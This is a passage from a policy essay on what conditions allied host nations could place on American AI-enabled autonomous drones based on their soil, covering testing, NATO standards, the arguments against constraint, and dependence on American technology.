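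Approving a drone's take-off is also different from approving what it attacks. If the drone picks its target an hour later, the officer needs a radio link to see the choice and stop the attack. Armed forces want autonomy largely because enemies jam such links. A strict rule of human approval would therefore remove much of the weapon's value in the conditions they bought it for. A host could accept weaker limits, such as a restricted search area, a list of permitted types of target and an order to return if the link fails.

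NATO could adopt such conditions for all its members. Its standardisation agreements already cover thousands of systems and procedures, from refuelling equipment to satellite images. With a shared standard for tests and logs, no host would have to make demands alone, and the United States would find it harder to find a more lenient host. But NATO works by consensus, so Washington could weaken or block the standard. Allies that wanted stricter conditions could agree on them among themselves, and these would have the most influence if the countries were within range of the same likely targets.

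### The case against constraint

Many allies want these weapons. The countries nearest to Russia gave up a landmine ban they had joined voluntarily. With fewer soldiers than Russia, they are unlikely to refuse machines that could make up part of the difference. Japan and the Philippines have accepted American missiles meant to deter China and may accept drones for the same reason. Such governments also see an American AI weapon on their soil as a sign that the United States will help defend them, so they may be reluctant to demand test results.

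Supporters also have a humanitarian argument. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, considers it plausible that AI will make targeting more accurate and help protect civilians. It describes systems that can pause an attack if they detect passers-by or the symbols on humanitarian sites. If these systems work, a host that barred them might get older weapons instead, with more civilian deaths. The study also warns that relying too much on AI could cause unintended fighting and leave less room for diplomacy. Only evidence about a particular system could show which effect was larger, which gives hosts another reason to ask for test results.

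Restraint could also favour rivals. Lin-Greenberg reported in 2020 that China had developed and exported drones that could find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Russia has used many Lancet loitering munitions in Ukraine, reportedly with AI targeting. Neither country depends on foreign hosts as much as the United States does, so conditions set by hosts would mostly restrict the United States. A host's veto could also weaken deterrence, as NATO feared over nuclear weapons in West Germany.

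This objection is strongest against outright bans and slow approval in a war for the host's own survival, and weaker against tests. A drone that mistakes a school for a barracks or attacks friendly troops does not help deter anyone, and a rival's willingness to field unreliable weapons is no reason to do the same.

Dependence on American technology may be the hardest problem for a partner to overcome. Building advanced AI takes skilled people, large amounts of data and expensive chips, some of them under export controls. According to the Belfer Center, smaller states cannot afford to build national models, but they can license commercial ones for military use. A government whose army relies on American software has reason to avoid a dispute over American drones. Washington could put pressure on that government by delaying a software update, without having to suspend the alliance as it did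 with New Zealand.

The French and German search for other suppliers could therefore strengthen their position as hosts, though they began it for other reasons. Expertise can help smaller countries too. Estonia gained a leading part in writing NATO's cyber doctrine despite its small armed forces, and Lin-Greenberg expects that allies who master military AI could gain similar influence. They would also be better able to understand the test results they asked for.

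An ally's position would also depend on whose war it was. A country that expects the drones to defend it has much to lose by refusing them. Spain and Italy did not regard the war on Iran as their own and turned American aircraft away without leaving the alliance. A host is therefore more likely to insist on conditions for AI when the United States wants to use bases there for a war elsewhere.
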